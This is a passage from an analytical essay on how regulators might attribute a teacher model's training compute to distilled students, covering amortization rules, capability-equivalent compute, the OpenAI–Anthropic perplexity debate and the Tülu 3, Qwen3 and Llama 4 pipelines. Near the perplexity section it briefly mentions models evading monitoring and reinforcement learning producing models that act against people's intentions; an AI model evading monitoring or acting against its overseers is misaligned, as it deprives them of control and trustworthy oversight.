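Assigning all of the teacher's training compute to the first student requires no forecast of later students, and the assigned amounts sum to the total. But the result depends on the order of training. If the university group's medical classifier were trained first, it would be assigned all of that compute, and every general-purpose student after it would be assigned none. The Shapley value averages over all possible orders instead of relying on one.

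With a forecast, every student gets the same share of the teacher's compute, set in advance. If the forecast is too high, much of that compute is never assigned to any student. In the table, the developer expected ten students and got four, which leaves 60 percent unassigned. Developers would also have a reason to overestimate the number of students, because a higher forecast lowers each student's total.

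Film studios follow a rule for correcting such forecasts, since they spend most of their money before they know what a film will earn. Under American accounting standards, as reproduced by PwC, a studio spreads a film's cost over its expected revenue and must review the forecast at every reporting date. If the forecast changes, the studio spreads the remaining cost over revenue from that year onward and leaves earlier years unchanged.

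Applied to teachers, this rule would assign all of the compute, but it would assign more to the later students. Suppose four students have each been assigned a tenth of the example teacher's compute when the developer cuts its forecast from ten students to six. The rule then splits the remaining 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP between the last two. Each of those totals 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP, while the first four stay at 4.2 × 10^24, even though all six models are identical.

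Restating earlier totals avoids this. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* recommends something similar for models that developers retire early. For example, when GPT-4 superseded GPT-3.5, the framework would have spread GPT-3.5's training emissions over its actual time in service, which raises emissions per token.

A later correction matters little in a carbon report, but with a compute threshold it can change a model's legal status long after training. In the table's example, the first student starts with a total of 3.73 × 10^25 FLOP. Its provider would have to manage systemic risk for nine months, then could stop when the fourth student appeared. The provider might not hear about that student if it belonged to another company.

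Restating a forecast can be worse, because totals can rise. If the developer expected ten students but withdrew the teacher after three, each student's total would rise from 4.2 × 10^24 to 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP. The providers would learn only after training that they should have taken precautions during it.

A fixed depreciation schedule sets each student's share of the teacher compute in advance. One version assigns each new student half of the remaining teacher compute, so the total assigned never exceeds the actual amount, however many students there are. The first student would total 1.89 × 10^25 FLOP, the second 9.7 × 10^24 and the third 5.1 × 10^24. Developers could calculate these totals without a forecast if they knew how many students had come before. But identical students would again have different totals, and only the first would exceed the European threshold.

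A schedule can also be based on time, as it is for hardware. According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, Amazon's cloud business spreads the emissions from making server racks evenly over six years. The framework describes time as a reasonable substitute when a machine's output is unknown, though it can mislead if usage varies a lot.

If a regulator spread the example teacher's compute evenly over two years, each quarter would be assigned 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A student that was the only one trained in its quarter would total 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and four students trained in the same quarter would total 1.6 × 10^24 each. Even a teacher's only student would be below the threshold, because the compute assigned to the other seven quarters would not be attributed to any student.

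A minimum share limits how far totals can fall. With a 10 percent minimum, the example student's total could never go below 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, however many students the teacher had. That would weaken the incentive to create extra students just to dilute the totals. Keeping the example student above the European threshold would require a minimum of about 26 percent. Beyond the fourth student, such a rule would no longer divide the teacher's compute. It would be a reduced form of full inheritance, in which every student is assigned the same fixed fraction and the assigned amounts add up to more than the teacher's compute.

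### Datasets that anyone can download

Nobody can count the users of a published dataset, because people can copy it, mix it with other data and train on it without telling anyone. Download counts are a poor substitute, since many downloads are never used to train a student and a single download can be used to train several.

*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) covers only the pre-training and validation that were the responsibility of Lucie's developer, the OpenLLM-France consortium, because unknown third parties can reuse and modify the model. It doesn't divide the impact among later users.

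A regulator could also have the publisher count all the generation compute toward its own student and let everyone else count none. The exemption for open resources that Casper and colleagues propose would work roughly this way if it included their possible exception for a developer's own recent releases. This would count the compute once, without anyone needing to know n. The publisher's student would total 1.28 × 10^24 FLOP, and an outsider's identical student would total 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission's exemption for public data has no such exception for the publisher.

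For a popular dataset, the exemption and equal division give similar totals. If the teacher's training counted and were divided among a thousand users, each would be assigned 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, about 8 percent of the example student's own training compute. But a new dataset has few users, so under equal division the first students trained on it would have much larger totals than identical students trained a year later.

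Exemptions can also accumulate. Suppose a student trained on twelve public datasets, each of which took as much compute to generate as the one in the example. The student's total would exceed 10^25 FLOP if all of that compute counted toward it. With the exemption, its total would be about 5 percent of that.

Casper and colleagues defend the exemption partly by arguing that open resources "already provide a zero-effort capability floor", so using them doesn't set a developer apart. This is a fair point about which developers deserve special attention, but using open resources doesn't make the student less capable. The argument also fits a threshold that rises with the floor better than a fixed one, and Casper and colleagues do want regulators to update thresholds regularly.

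### When a shared teacher is worth training

Amortization was useful to engineers before regulators had any interest in it, because it helps them decide whether a teacher is worth the compute. The most detailed analysis is *Distillation Scaling Laws*, in which Busbridge and colleagues trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula for the student's loss. In outline, it is

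L_S = L_T + g · (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

L_S and L_T are the student's and teacher's losses. N_S is the student's parameter count and D_S is the number of tokens it trains on, so the bracket shrinks as either grows. A, B and the exponents are constants fitted to the experiments. The factor g depends on the teacher's loss and on how that compares with the loss the student would have reached without a teacher. The formula predicted losses to within about 1 percent.

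The factor g is there because a better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Past a certain point, the teacher becomes too hard for the student to imitate, and the student's loss goes up again. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* found a similar pattern in accuracy. A student with 1.7 billion parameters gained 4.3 percent across 15 tests from a teacher of its own size, but only 2.8 percent from a teacher with 8 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens. Training the larger teacher took almost five times as much compute, so under equal division its student would be assigned much more teacher compute for a smaller gain.

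Busbridge and colleagues used the formula to find the best student of a given size for a given compute budget, under different assumptions about how much teacher compute to include. If n students share stored soft labels and split the teacher compute equally, the weights on teacher compute, a and b, are both 1/n. Among the cases they examined, counting all the teacher compute corresponds to a single student, and counting none of it, which they call a "fully amortized teacher", corresponds to an unlimited number of students.

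If a teacher must be trained for a single student, training the student directly on the data always beats distillation for the same total compute, which the researchers consider unsurprising. Distillation can do better, up to a limit, only if the teacher already exists or will be used for a family of students.

The study doesn't calculate how many students would justify training a new teacher, and it covers only soft labels. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to hold for students trained on generated text, but they didn't test this.

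### Break-even points in measured energy

Lambert and Luccioni calculated break-even points in a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Their energy figures include running the 32-billion-parameter teacher but not training it.

Their distilled students needed somewhat less training than ordinary ones because they stopped improving sooner. With 7 billion parameters, a student took 18.45 kilowatt-hours to train in the ordinary way and 16.35 from stored soft labels, a saving of 2.1. Producing the labels took 11.0 kilowatt-hours. The break-even number of runs is the energy spent on the teacher divided by the saving per run:

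n* = E_teacher / (E_ordinary − E_distilled)

This gives 11.0 / 2.1, or a little over five runs. The table shows the results for all three sizes, along with each student's quality, defined as the share of the teacher's performance it kept.

| Student's parameters | Break-even runs, soft labels | Break-even runs, generated text | Quality: ordinary training / soft labels / generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
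| 1 billion | 10 | 11 | 69% / 70% / 71% |
| 7 billion | 5 to 6 | 6 | 90% / 78% / 79% |
| 13 billion | 4 | 2 to 3 | 99% / 82% / 85% |

Larger students reach the break-even point sooner because each run saves more energy. Lambert and Luccioni conclude that distillation's efficiency depends mainly on how often developers reuse the teacher's outputs, and advise reusing existing outputs before generating more.

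The formula compares only energy, and at the two larger sizes the distilled students were clearly worse than ordinarily trained ones. Training six 7-billion-parameter students on one set of soft labels would save a little energy, but each student would still be weaker. Only the 1-billion-parameter students had both slightly better quality and, after ten or eleven runs, lower energy use. The figures come from one family of models on one type of chip, and the researchers recommend recalculating them for any other setup.

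Including the teacher's training would raise the break-even points a great deal. The example student's own training took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a range of compute reductions from distillation, with a factor of ten at the upper end. At that reduction, ordinary training would have taken 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so distillation would save 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP per student. The total saving would exceed the teacher's 3.68 × 10^25 FLOP after nine students. If distillation had only halved the compute, it would take 77 students.

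### An average cost is a poor measure of capability

A figure that depends on the number of students makes sense for a resource account because it gives the average compute per student, which a developer needs when planning a family of models. Later corrections move compute between entries without changing the total.

Even so, people who do this accounting are wary of publishing only the divided figure. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* advises developers to report training emissions separately and disclose how they spread them, because the field hasn't agreed on a method. Lambert and Luccioni want developers to report energy with and without the teacher's work and state how much reuse they assumed. Anyone who disagrees with the assumed n can then redo the division.

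The carbon framework would assign all of a teacher's training to the teacher and none to its students, because it treats distillation like recycling under the cut-off method. The framework lists encouraging distillation as an advantage of this rule, since a student takes less compute to train.

A compute threshold needs a figure that tracks what a model can do. Busbridge and colleagues' formula for a student's loss doesn't include the number of other students, so if the example teacher goes from one student to a hundred, the first student's predicted loss stays the same while its amortized total falls from 3.73 × 10^25 to 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP, a factor of 44.

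The number n measures how many developers have used a teacher, not how ordinary its abilities are. Sometimes a teacher with a hundred students will have become a commodity, and its students will no longer stand out. But the most capable model in the world could also acquire a hundred students within weeks of its release, and equal division would put all of them below the European threshold.

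## Measuring the student by capability-equivalent compute

Every rule so far counts some or all of the compute that went into producing a student. A regulator could instead measure the finished student. Capability-equivalent compute is the amount of compute that a reference training method without a teacher would need to match the student's measured performance. If an 8-billion-parameter student predicts text as well as an ordinary model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, its capability-equivalent compute is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, regardless of which model taught it or how much text the teacher's owner discarded.

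Epoch AI similarly estimates training compute from benchmark scores, but a distilled student's high score makes its estimate exceed the compute used to train the student. Epoch AI treats that excess as an error, whereas capability-equivalent compute is meant to capture it.

### From loss to compute

The calculation runs a scaling law backwards. A scaling law for ordinary training has the form

L = E + A·C^(−α)

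L is the model's loss and C is its training compute. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate A and the exponent α by training a series of reference models. The difference L − E is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. Putting in the student's loss L_S and solving for compute gives

C_eq = [A / (L_S − E)]^(1/α)

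The constant A drops out if there is a conventionally trained model with the same own training compute as the student. Calling the two reducible losses R_0 for the conventional model and R_S for the student,

C_eq = Own(S) · (R_0 / R_S)^(1/α)

If the example student's reducible loss is 12 percent below that of a conventional model with the same 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, the ratio R_0 / R_S is 1/0.88, or about 1.14. The formula raises this ratio to the 20th power if α = 0.05 and to the 25th if α = 0.04.

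| Exponent α | Student's advantage as a multiple of its own compute | Capability-equivalent compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 71 | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| 0.04 | 24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 0.05 | 13 | 6.2 × 10^24 |
| 0.15 | 2.3 | 1.1 × 10^24 |

Whether the student exceeds the European threshold depends on whether the exponent α is above or below about 0.042. Loss falls so slowly with compute that small differences in loss correspond to very large differences in compute. At α = 0.05, ten times as much compute removes only 11 percent of the reducible loss.

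Published exponents vary by more than the difference between 0.04 and 0.05. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found a compute exponent of about 0.05, but they fitted a curve with no floor (E = 0). The Chinchilla paper (Hoffmann et al., 2022) estimated a floor of 1.69, and its fit implies an exponent of about 0.15. That exponent would give the example student a capability-equivalent compute of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, less than its total under the generation-only rule.

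The two fits give similar results despite their different parameters, because the one with the higher floor also has the larger exponent. Anshumann and colleagues' 300-million-parameter student reached a loss of 2.75 with soft labels and 2.81 without them. With no floor and an exponent of 0.05, the soft labels were worth 1.5 times the compute. With the Chinchilla floor and exponent, they were worth 1.4 times. But combining the Chinchilla floor with the 0.05 exponent would give a factor of 3. The comparison is rough because all three studies measured loss on different text. The rule therefore has to specify the whole curve and the test text.

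Measurement error grows in the same way. At α = 0.05, a 1 percent error in the reducible loss changes the compute equivalent by about 22 percent. To stay within the European Commission's 30 percent margin for ordinary compute estimates, a provider would have to know the reducible loss to within about 1.3 percent.

### Which conventional method, and from which year?

The example compares the student with a conventional model trained on the same amount of compute, but equal compute doesn't determine the conventional model's size. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens takes little compute to run, but it isn't the best model that can be trained with 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. By the usual rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, the best model would have about 63 billion parameters and train on 1.3 trillion tokens. If its reducible loss were 5 percent lower than the small conventional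 model's, the student's advantage would shrink from 12 percent to about 7 percent. The student's capability-equivalent compute at α = 0.05 would fall from 6.2 × 10^24 to 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

If the reference model must be the same size as the student, there may be no equivalent amount of compute. Beyond some point, more text barely helps a model with 8 billion parameters, so a good enough student could beat any conventional model of its size. It is safer to compare the student with the best model that can be trained with each compute budget, whatever its size.

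The date of the reference method matters even more, because ordinary training keeps improving. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* combined capability scores with training compute data and estimated that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a model trained without a teacher on 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP about 20 months after the reference date would pass 10^25 FLOP in capability-equivalent terms, solely because training methods had improved.

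On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes post-training. A commenter there pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and argued that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP by itself could miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP instead.

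If the improvement was sixfold a year, a model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train in late 2026 would have needed about 10^28 FLOP with the methods of late 2023. Its raw compute would be below the American threshold, while its capability-equivalent compute would be about a hundred times the threshold. The second figure describes the model better, but it requires extrapolating the reference curve far beyond its data, because nobody has trained a model on that scale with 2023 methods.

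A regulator could update the reference method every year to avoid this. The example student's 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP would then fall to about 1.0 × 10^24 a year later, although the student hadn't changed. A frozen reference ties the threshold to a fixed level of capability, which more and more models pass, while a moving reference raises that level as methods improve. Erben and colleagues prefer to target the most advanced models, partly because fixed capability levels are increasingly hard to track through compute. That is a reason to use the moving reference, but the regulator would have to re-estimate the curve each year.

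The yearly rate is unsettled. Estimates depend heavily on which models are in the sample, since an early model that used its compute poorly makes every later one look efficient. The rate may also have changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its capability index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before.

### Effective compute and compute-equivalent gain

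AI developers have used a closely related measure, effective compute, to decide when to test their models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) described it as roughly the compute a model would have needed without improvements in training techniques, and suggested tracking it through loss on test text. The company committed to new tests whenever effective compute rose fourfold. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) called for tests at every doubling, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2024) aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. Anthropic's October 2024 revision kept the fourfold increase as its definition of a notably more capable model.

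At α = 0.05, a fourfold step lowers reducible loss by 6.7 percent, so the example student's 12 percent advantage is worth nearly two steps. A developer that followed the 2023 definition would have to notice this progress even though the student's raw compute was small, because the trigger depended on performance and not on who had used the compute.

These policies compared each model only with the same developer's earlier models, so an error in the curve's overall level did little harm. A legal threshold depends on that level, which must be the same for every company.

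The compute-equivalent gain of a single improvement is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same benefit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues introduced the measure in a 2023 paper, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Most of the post-training techniques they surveyed, such as teaching a model to use tools, had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent as much compute as the original training run.

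For a distilled student, the gain is C_eq / Own(S), which is 13 in the example at α = 0.05. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for a factor of up to about ten, which amounts to assuming the same compute-equivalent gain for all reused models. A common factor is much easier to apply because it requires no testing. But some students gain almost nothing from their teachers, and a few get worse, so a common factor would overstate their figures, a problem that measuring each student avoids.

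### Joining benchmarks into one scale

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, which is only an indirect measure of what it can do. The obvious alternative is to use scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) compares methods for predicting these scores. Some predict a score directly from compute or release date. Others first predict a general measure, such as the main statistical factor behind scores on many benchmarks, and then use it to predict the score. Capability-equivalent compute would use the same relationships in reverse, to estimate compute from a student's scores.

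A single benchmark is a poor basis for estimating capability-equivalent compute because it stops separating models once they all do well. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4, GPT-4o 88.7 and GPT-4.1 90.2, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Scores can't go much above 93 percent because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors. On an S-shaped curve from 25 percent (guessing) to that ceiling, the 1.5 points between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 represent as much capability as about 7 points in the middle. Small chance differences in score near the ceiling would therefore change the compute equivalent a lot.

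The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by combining about 40 benchmarks. Each model has one number for its capability, c. Each benchmark has a difficulty d and a slope k, which sets how quickly scores rise from the bottom to the top. In its simplest form, the expected score is

Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(c − d)))

A computer then finds the values of c, d and k that best fit all the known scores at once. Hard benchmarks distinguish between strong models, easy ones distinguish between weak models, and models tested on both connect the two scales. Two students' figures can therefore be compared even if the students were not tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that a single number oversimplifies capability, that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks, and that results vary with how the tests are run.

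Converting the index into FLOP requires another curve, from index points to compute, which adds uncertainty. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If a tenfold increase in compute raised the score by ten points under the reference method (an invented figure), that interval would span nearly a factor of 5 in compute. Gemini 3 Pro is a prominent model that many people have tested, so the interval would probably be wider for a start-up's small student with scores on a handful of benchmarks.

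Narrow students are harder still to measure this way. In DeepSeek's comparison, R1's 7-billion-parameter student beat the 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on both mathematics tests, but did worse on science and programming. The student's compute equivalent would therefore be higher than the larger model's on a mathematics benchmark and lower on a science one, and averaging the two would hide the difference. A student trained only to find software vulnerabilities could look harmless on a general index. A regulator worried about particular dangers would need a separate scale for each.

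### The perplexity proposal and Anthropic's reply

In late 2026 the two leading American developers publicly debated whether loss could serve as a common measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed loss as a way to compare developers and a basis for shared safety standards. Perplexity expresses how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, and its logarithm is the loss, so both rank models in the same order.

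OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on text from its own codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 was at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

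A week later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, used the idea to propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They didn't say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

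Unlike any of the accounting rules, a limit of this kind would apply to a student and its teacher in the same way, without records of who generated what. It would also capture gains from better methods, which a FLOP count misses. For that reason, a METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thought perplexity was much better than compute alone, though perhaps not exactly the right measure.

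Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool, published Anthropic's loss curve, and set out three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

The main limitation of loss is that it measures only pre-training and leaves out reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

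| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. GPT-4o and o3 would have nearly the same capability-equivalent compute on a loss curve, but would differ by a factor of about 160 on a curve for the index, using the invented slope of ten points per tenfold increase in compute. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show a smaller gap, with index scores of 130, 133 and 140 despite nearly identical losses. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper one.

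The choice of measure matters because students learn from teachers at different stages. A student that trains on soft labels throughout pre-training should reach a lower loss as a result. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student learned from R1's solutions after pre-training, so its pre-training loss would be the same as the base model's and would show no gain. Measuring the finished model's loss might not help either, because learning to solve problems step by step doesn't necessarily make a model better at predicting ordinary text.

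Kaplan's second objection, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that a developer could get around the limit while giving up almost nothing, by changing how a model is trained so that its loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. This is a serious weakness in a legal measure, because developers would have a reason to want low scores if high ones brought legal duties. The usual worry about benchmarks is that scores are inflated, but it is easier to make a good model do badly on a test than to make a bad one do well. Raw compute is harder to fake in this way, because using less of it usually makes the model worse.

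The third objection is that a cap on pre-training would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Faisal describes the feared result as smaller pre-trained models with more post-training. A small student distilled from a strong reasoning model would fit that description.

Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Mowshowitz points out that perplexity varies with the training data and with the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Kaplan warns that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, since each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units. Dividing the loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens would correct for differences between tokenizers. The data would still differ, and a student trained mostly on rewritten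 questions and answers might do worse on raw web pages than an equally able model trained on more of them. A regulator would need its own secret test text and access to the probabilities each model assigns to it.

Kaplan would measure the trained model's overall capability, for example with the Epoch index, and would also test whether the model can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. The proposal sets capability thresholds and does not convert capability into compute.

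### Does the conversion into compute add anything?

Once the reference curve is fixed, higher capability always means a higher compute equivalent, so a student's equivalent exceeds 10^25 FLOP exactly when its loss is below a certain value. At α = 0.05, the example student would cross the threshold if its reducible loss were 14.1 percent below the conventional model's. At α = 0.04, 11.4 percent would be enough. A regulator could state the threshold in the rule as a loss or an index score. Providers would then know what to measure, and nobody could dispute the exponent again in each case.

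Both versions do well on capability tracking, because identical students get identical figures, and on division invariance, because buying data from a supplier or publishing it doesn't change the figure. Neither is additive. The figures for ten copies of the example student would add up to 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, most of which nobody spent. Both also fail on advance knowledge, which is the main reason Erben and colleagues still regard training compute as the best available proxy before deployment.

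A developer could try to forecast the student's loss instead. Busbridge and colleagues' formula predicts it to within about 1 percent from the teacher's loss, the student's size and the number of tokens. If three-quarters of the loss is irreducible, an error of 1 percent in the total is an error of 4 percent in the reducible part. For the example student at α = 0.05, the resulting compute estimate would range from 2.8 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which includes the threshold. A developer that trains its student on a closed model's outputs also doesn't know the teacher's loss. It could still measure the student's loss at intervals during training and find out before the model was finished whether it had crossed the threshold.

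Expressing capability in FLOP helps in laws that already have a compute threshold. Benchmark scores rank models, but a five-point gap has no fixed meaning, whereas "as good as an ordinary model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP" can be compared with the statutory threshold. Such an estimate couldn't trigger the European presumption, which depends on computation actually used. But it could be evidence when the Commission considers designating a student for its capabilities, or when a provider argues that its model is weaker than expected from its cumulative compute. The conversion also helps a regulator choose an initial capability threshold that matches the old compute threshold for ordinary models.

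Auditors could also use the ratio of equivalent to own compute to decide which models to investigate. A ratio of 13 suggests that something besides the student's own compute contributed to its capability, and would justify asking its developer about teachers. It wouldn't prove distillation, because about 17 months of ordinary progress since the reference date would produce the same ratio if progress is sixfold each year.

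## The rules applied to published training pipelines

Developers usually publish a model's size and the number of tokens it trained on, which is enough to estimate its own training compute. They publish much less about the models that wrote, graded or selected the training data. Four pipelines, one from 2026, show how far each attribution rule can be applied using the published figures. FLOP figures without a named source are estimates based on parameter and token counts.

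### Preference data from many outside models

AllenAI built Tülu 3 405B on the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Erben and colleagues estimate that Tülu's preference stage added about 5 × 10^20 FLOP.

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gives enough detail to estimate the other stages. Before the preference stage, the model trained twice on almost a million example answers, which took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP if the answers averaged 1,000 tokens. After the preference stage, it had 75 steps of reinforcement learning. Those steps took at most 3 × 10^21 FLOP when estimated from tokens, or 1.3 × 10^22 when estimated from chip time, if the 240 training chips were H100s running at the European Commission's assumed 50 percent utilization. The two estimates differ by more than a factor of four, but with either one, AllenAI's own work comes to less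 than 0.1 percent of the compute that went into the weights it started from.

For the preference data, AllenAI sampled answers to each prompt from four of a pool of 22 outside models, then graded the answers with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Writing the answers took little compute. The 21 open models in the pool average about 19 billion parameters, so writing four 500-token answers to each of the 271,000 prompts for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu would take about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Grading them with GPT-4o probably took much more, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's size. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) estimates that grading cost about $10,000. At Heim and Koessler's prices, that would buy 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is best read as an upper limit because OpenAI's price presumably covers more than computing. If GPT-4o used 100 billion parameters per token and processed 10,000 tokens per prompt, grading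 would have taken about 5 × 10^20 FLOP.

That uncertainty hardly affects a generation-only total, since even the upper limit is 2 percent of the 7 × 10^23 FLOP used to train the 8-billion-parameter base model. But full inheritance requires adding the training compute of all 22 models, and nobody outside OpenAI could calculate that total. The pool included four Qwen2.5 models, each trained on about 18 trillion tokens, and Llama 3.1 70B, trained on about 15 trillion. Training these five took 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which alone would put the small Tülu at twice the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

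The choice of grader also changes that sum far more than it changes the student's performance. In a test on 10,000 prompts, models averaged 57.3 across a set of benchmarks when trained on GPT-4o's ratings and 57.2 when trained on Llama 3.1 405B's. With Llama as the grader, full inheritance would have added almost no compute to Tülu 3 405B's total, because the grader and the student share a base model.

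*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* goes further and uses no strong models. One small model writes all the preferred answers, and an even smaller one writes the rejected ones. The student learns from the difference in quality between them, so neither model has to be better than the student. The student would inherit far less compute than it would with AllenAI's pool, even where the training worked about as well.

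UltraFeedback, the dataset whose method AllenAI adapted, has the same problem with 17 models. It contains about 64,000 prompts with four answers each, or roughly 15,000 answers per model. Some of the original models, such as WizardLM, were no longer accessible by the time AllenAI updated the pool, so a regulator couldn't reconstruct their share by running them again. The share also depends on the unit of measurement. Lambert and colleagues recombined the same answers into 383,000 preferred-and-rejected pairs and found no improvement on average. A proportional share based on pairs would have risen about sixfold, even though the models generated no new answers.

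### Small models taught by larger siblings

Alibaba's Qwen3 family has eight models, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives the size of each and a common pre-training set of about 36 trillion tokens. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, therefore took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to pre-train, and the 8-billion-parameter model took 1.7 × 10^24.

The smaller models learned from one or both of two larger models in the same family: a 32-billion-parameter model and a flagship with 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active per token. The flagship is the stronger of the two but took less compute to train, at 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP compared with 6.9 × 10^24 for the 32-billion-parameter model. A student taught only by the flagship would therefore be assigned less teacher compute than one taught only by the 32-billion-parameter model.

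Under full inheritance, Qwen3-8B totals 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP with the flagship as its only teacher, 8.6 × 10^24 with only the other teacher, and 1.3 × 10^25 with both. Only the last total exceeds the European threshold. With both teachers, even the 0.6-billion-parameter model would total 1.2 × 10^25, about 90 times its own training compute.

The compute for running these teachers matters much less. A 32-billion-parameter teacher would have to grade 270 billion tokens to add 1 percent to Qwen3-8B's total. A teacher's share can look larger when measured in chip-hours, because the teacher has to be available throughout on-policy distillation. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, estimates that using DeepSeek's R1 as a live teacher would require at least one extra eight-chip server. The actual training took 13,109 chip-hours and could run on a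 single server. Running a second server for the same time would double the chip-hours, no matter how few tokens the teacher graded.

The larger unknown is the compute used to generate pre-training data. Earlier Qwen2.5 models, including versions specialized in mathematics and code, generated "trillions" of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, and code. The Qwen team doesn't give the exact number of tokens, the sizes of the models that generated them, or the amount of text it discarded. If the team generated 5 trillion tokens, the compute would be 7 × 10^22 FLOP with a 7-billion-parameter model and 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP with a 72-billion-parameter one. The second figure is more than five times the smallest Qwen3 model's own training compute.

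Selecting the data may have taken as much compute as generating it. The team labelled more than 30 trillion tokens for subject, educational value and safety. A 7-billion-parameter labeller would have used 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, but the actual labeller's size isn't given. All eight models shared the resulting dataset, so an accounting could attribute either all of the labelling compute or an eighth of it to each model.

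The Qwen2.5 models are ancestors as well. If the 72-billion-parameter version generated some of the text, full inheritance would add its 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP to every Qwen3 model. The two large teachers would then exceed the threshold themselves. Alibaba used strong-to-weak distillation again for the small Qwen3-VL models, which can also process images (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025), so the same compute could pass to a third generation.

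Qwen3 is unusual in also allowing a rough estimate of capability-equivalent compute. The team reports that the Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters perform about as well as Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion, respectively. With Qwen2.5 as the reference method, the capability-equivalent compute of Qwen3-8B's base model is 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than the 1.7 × 10^24 it took to train. The estimates for the other four are also within about 15 percent of their training compute. This comparison was made before distillation, so the finished models would need a separate one. Qwen2.5 may also have been trained with the help of teacher models.

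### A teacher that was still training

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick learned from Behemoth, a teacher model that was still training when Meta released Maverick. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) lists 17 billion active parameters for Maverick and 288 billion for Behemoth. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* gives Maverick's training set as 22 trillion tokens, so Maverick's own training took 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

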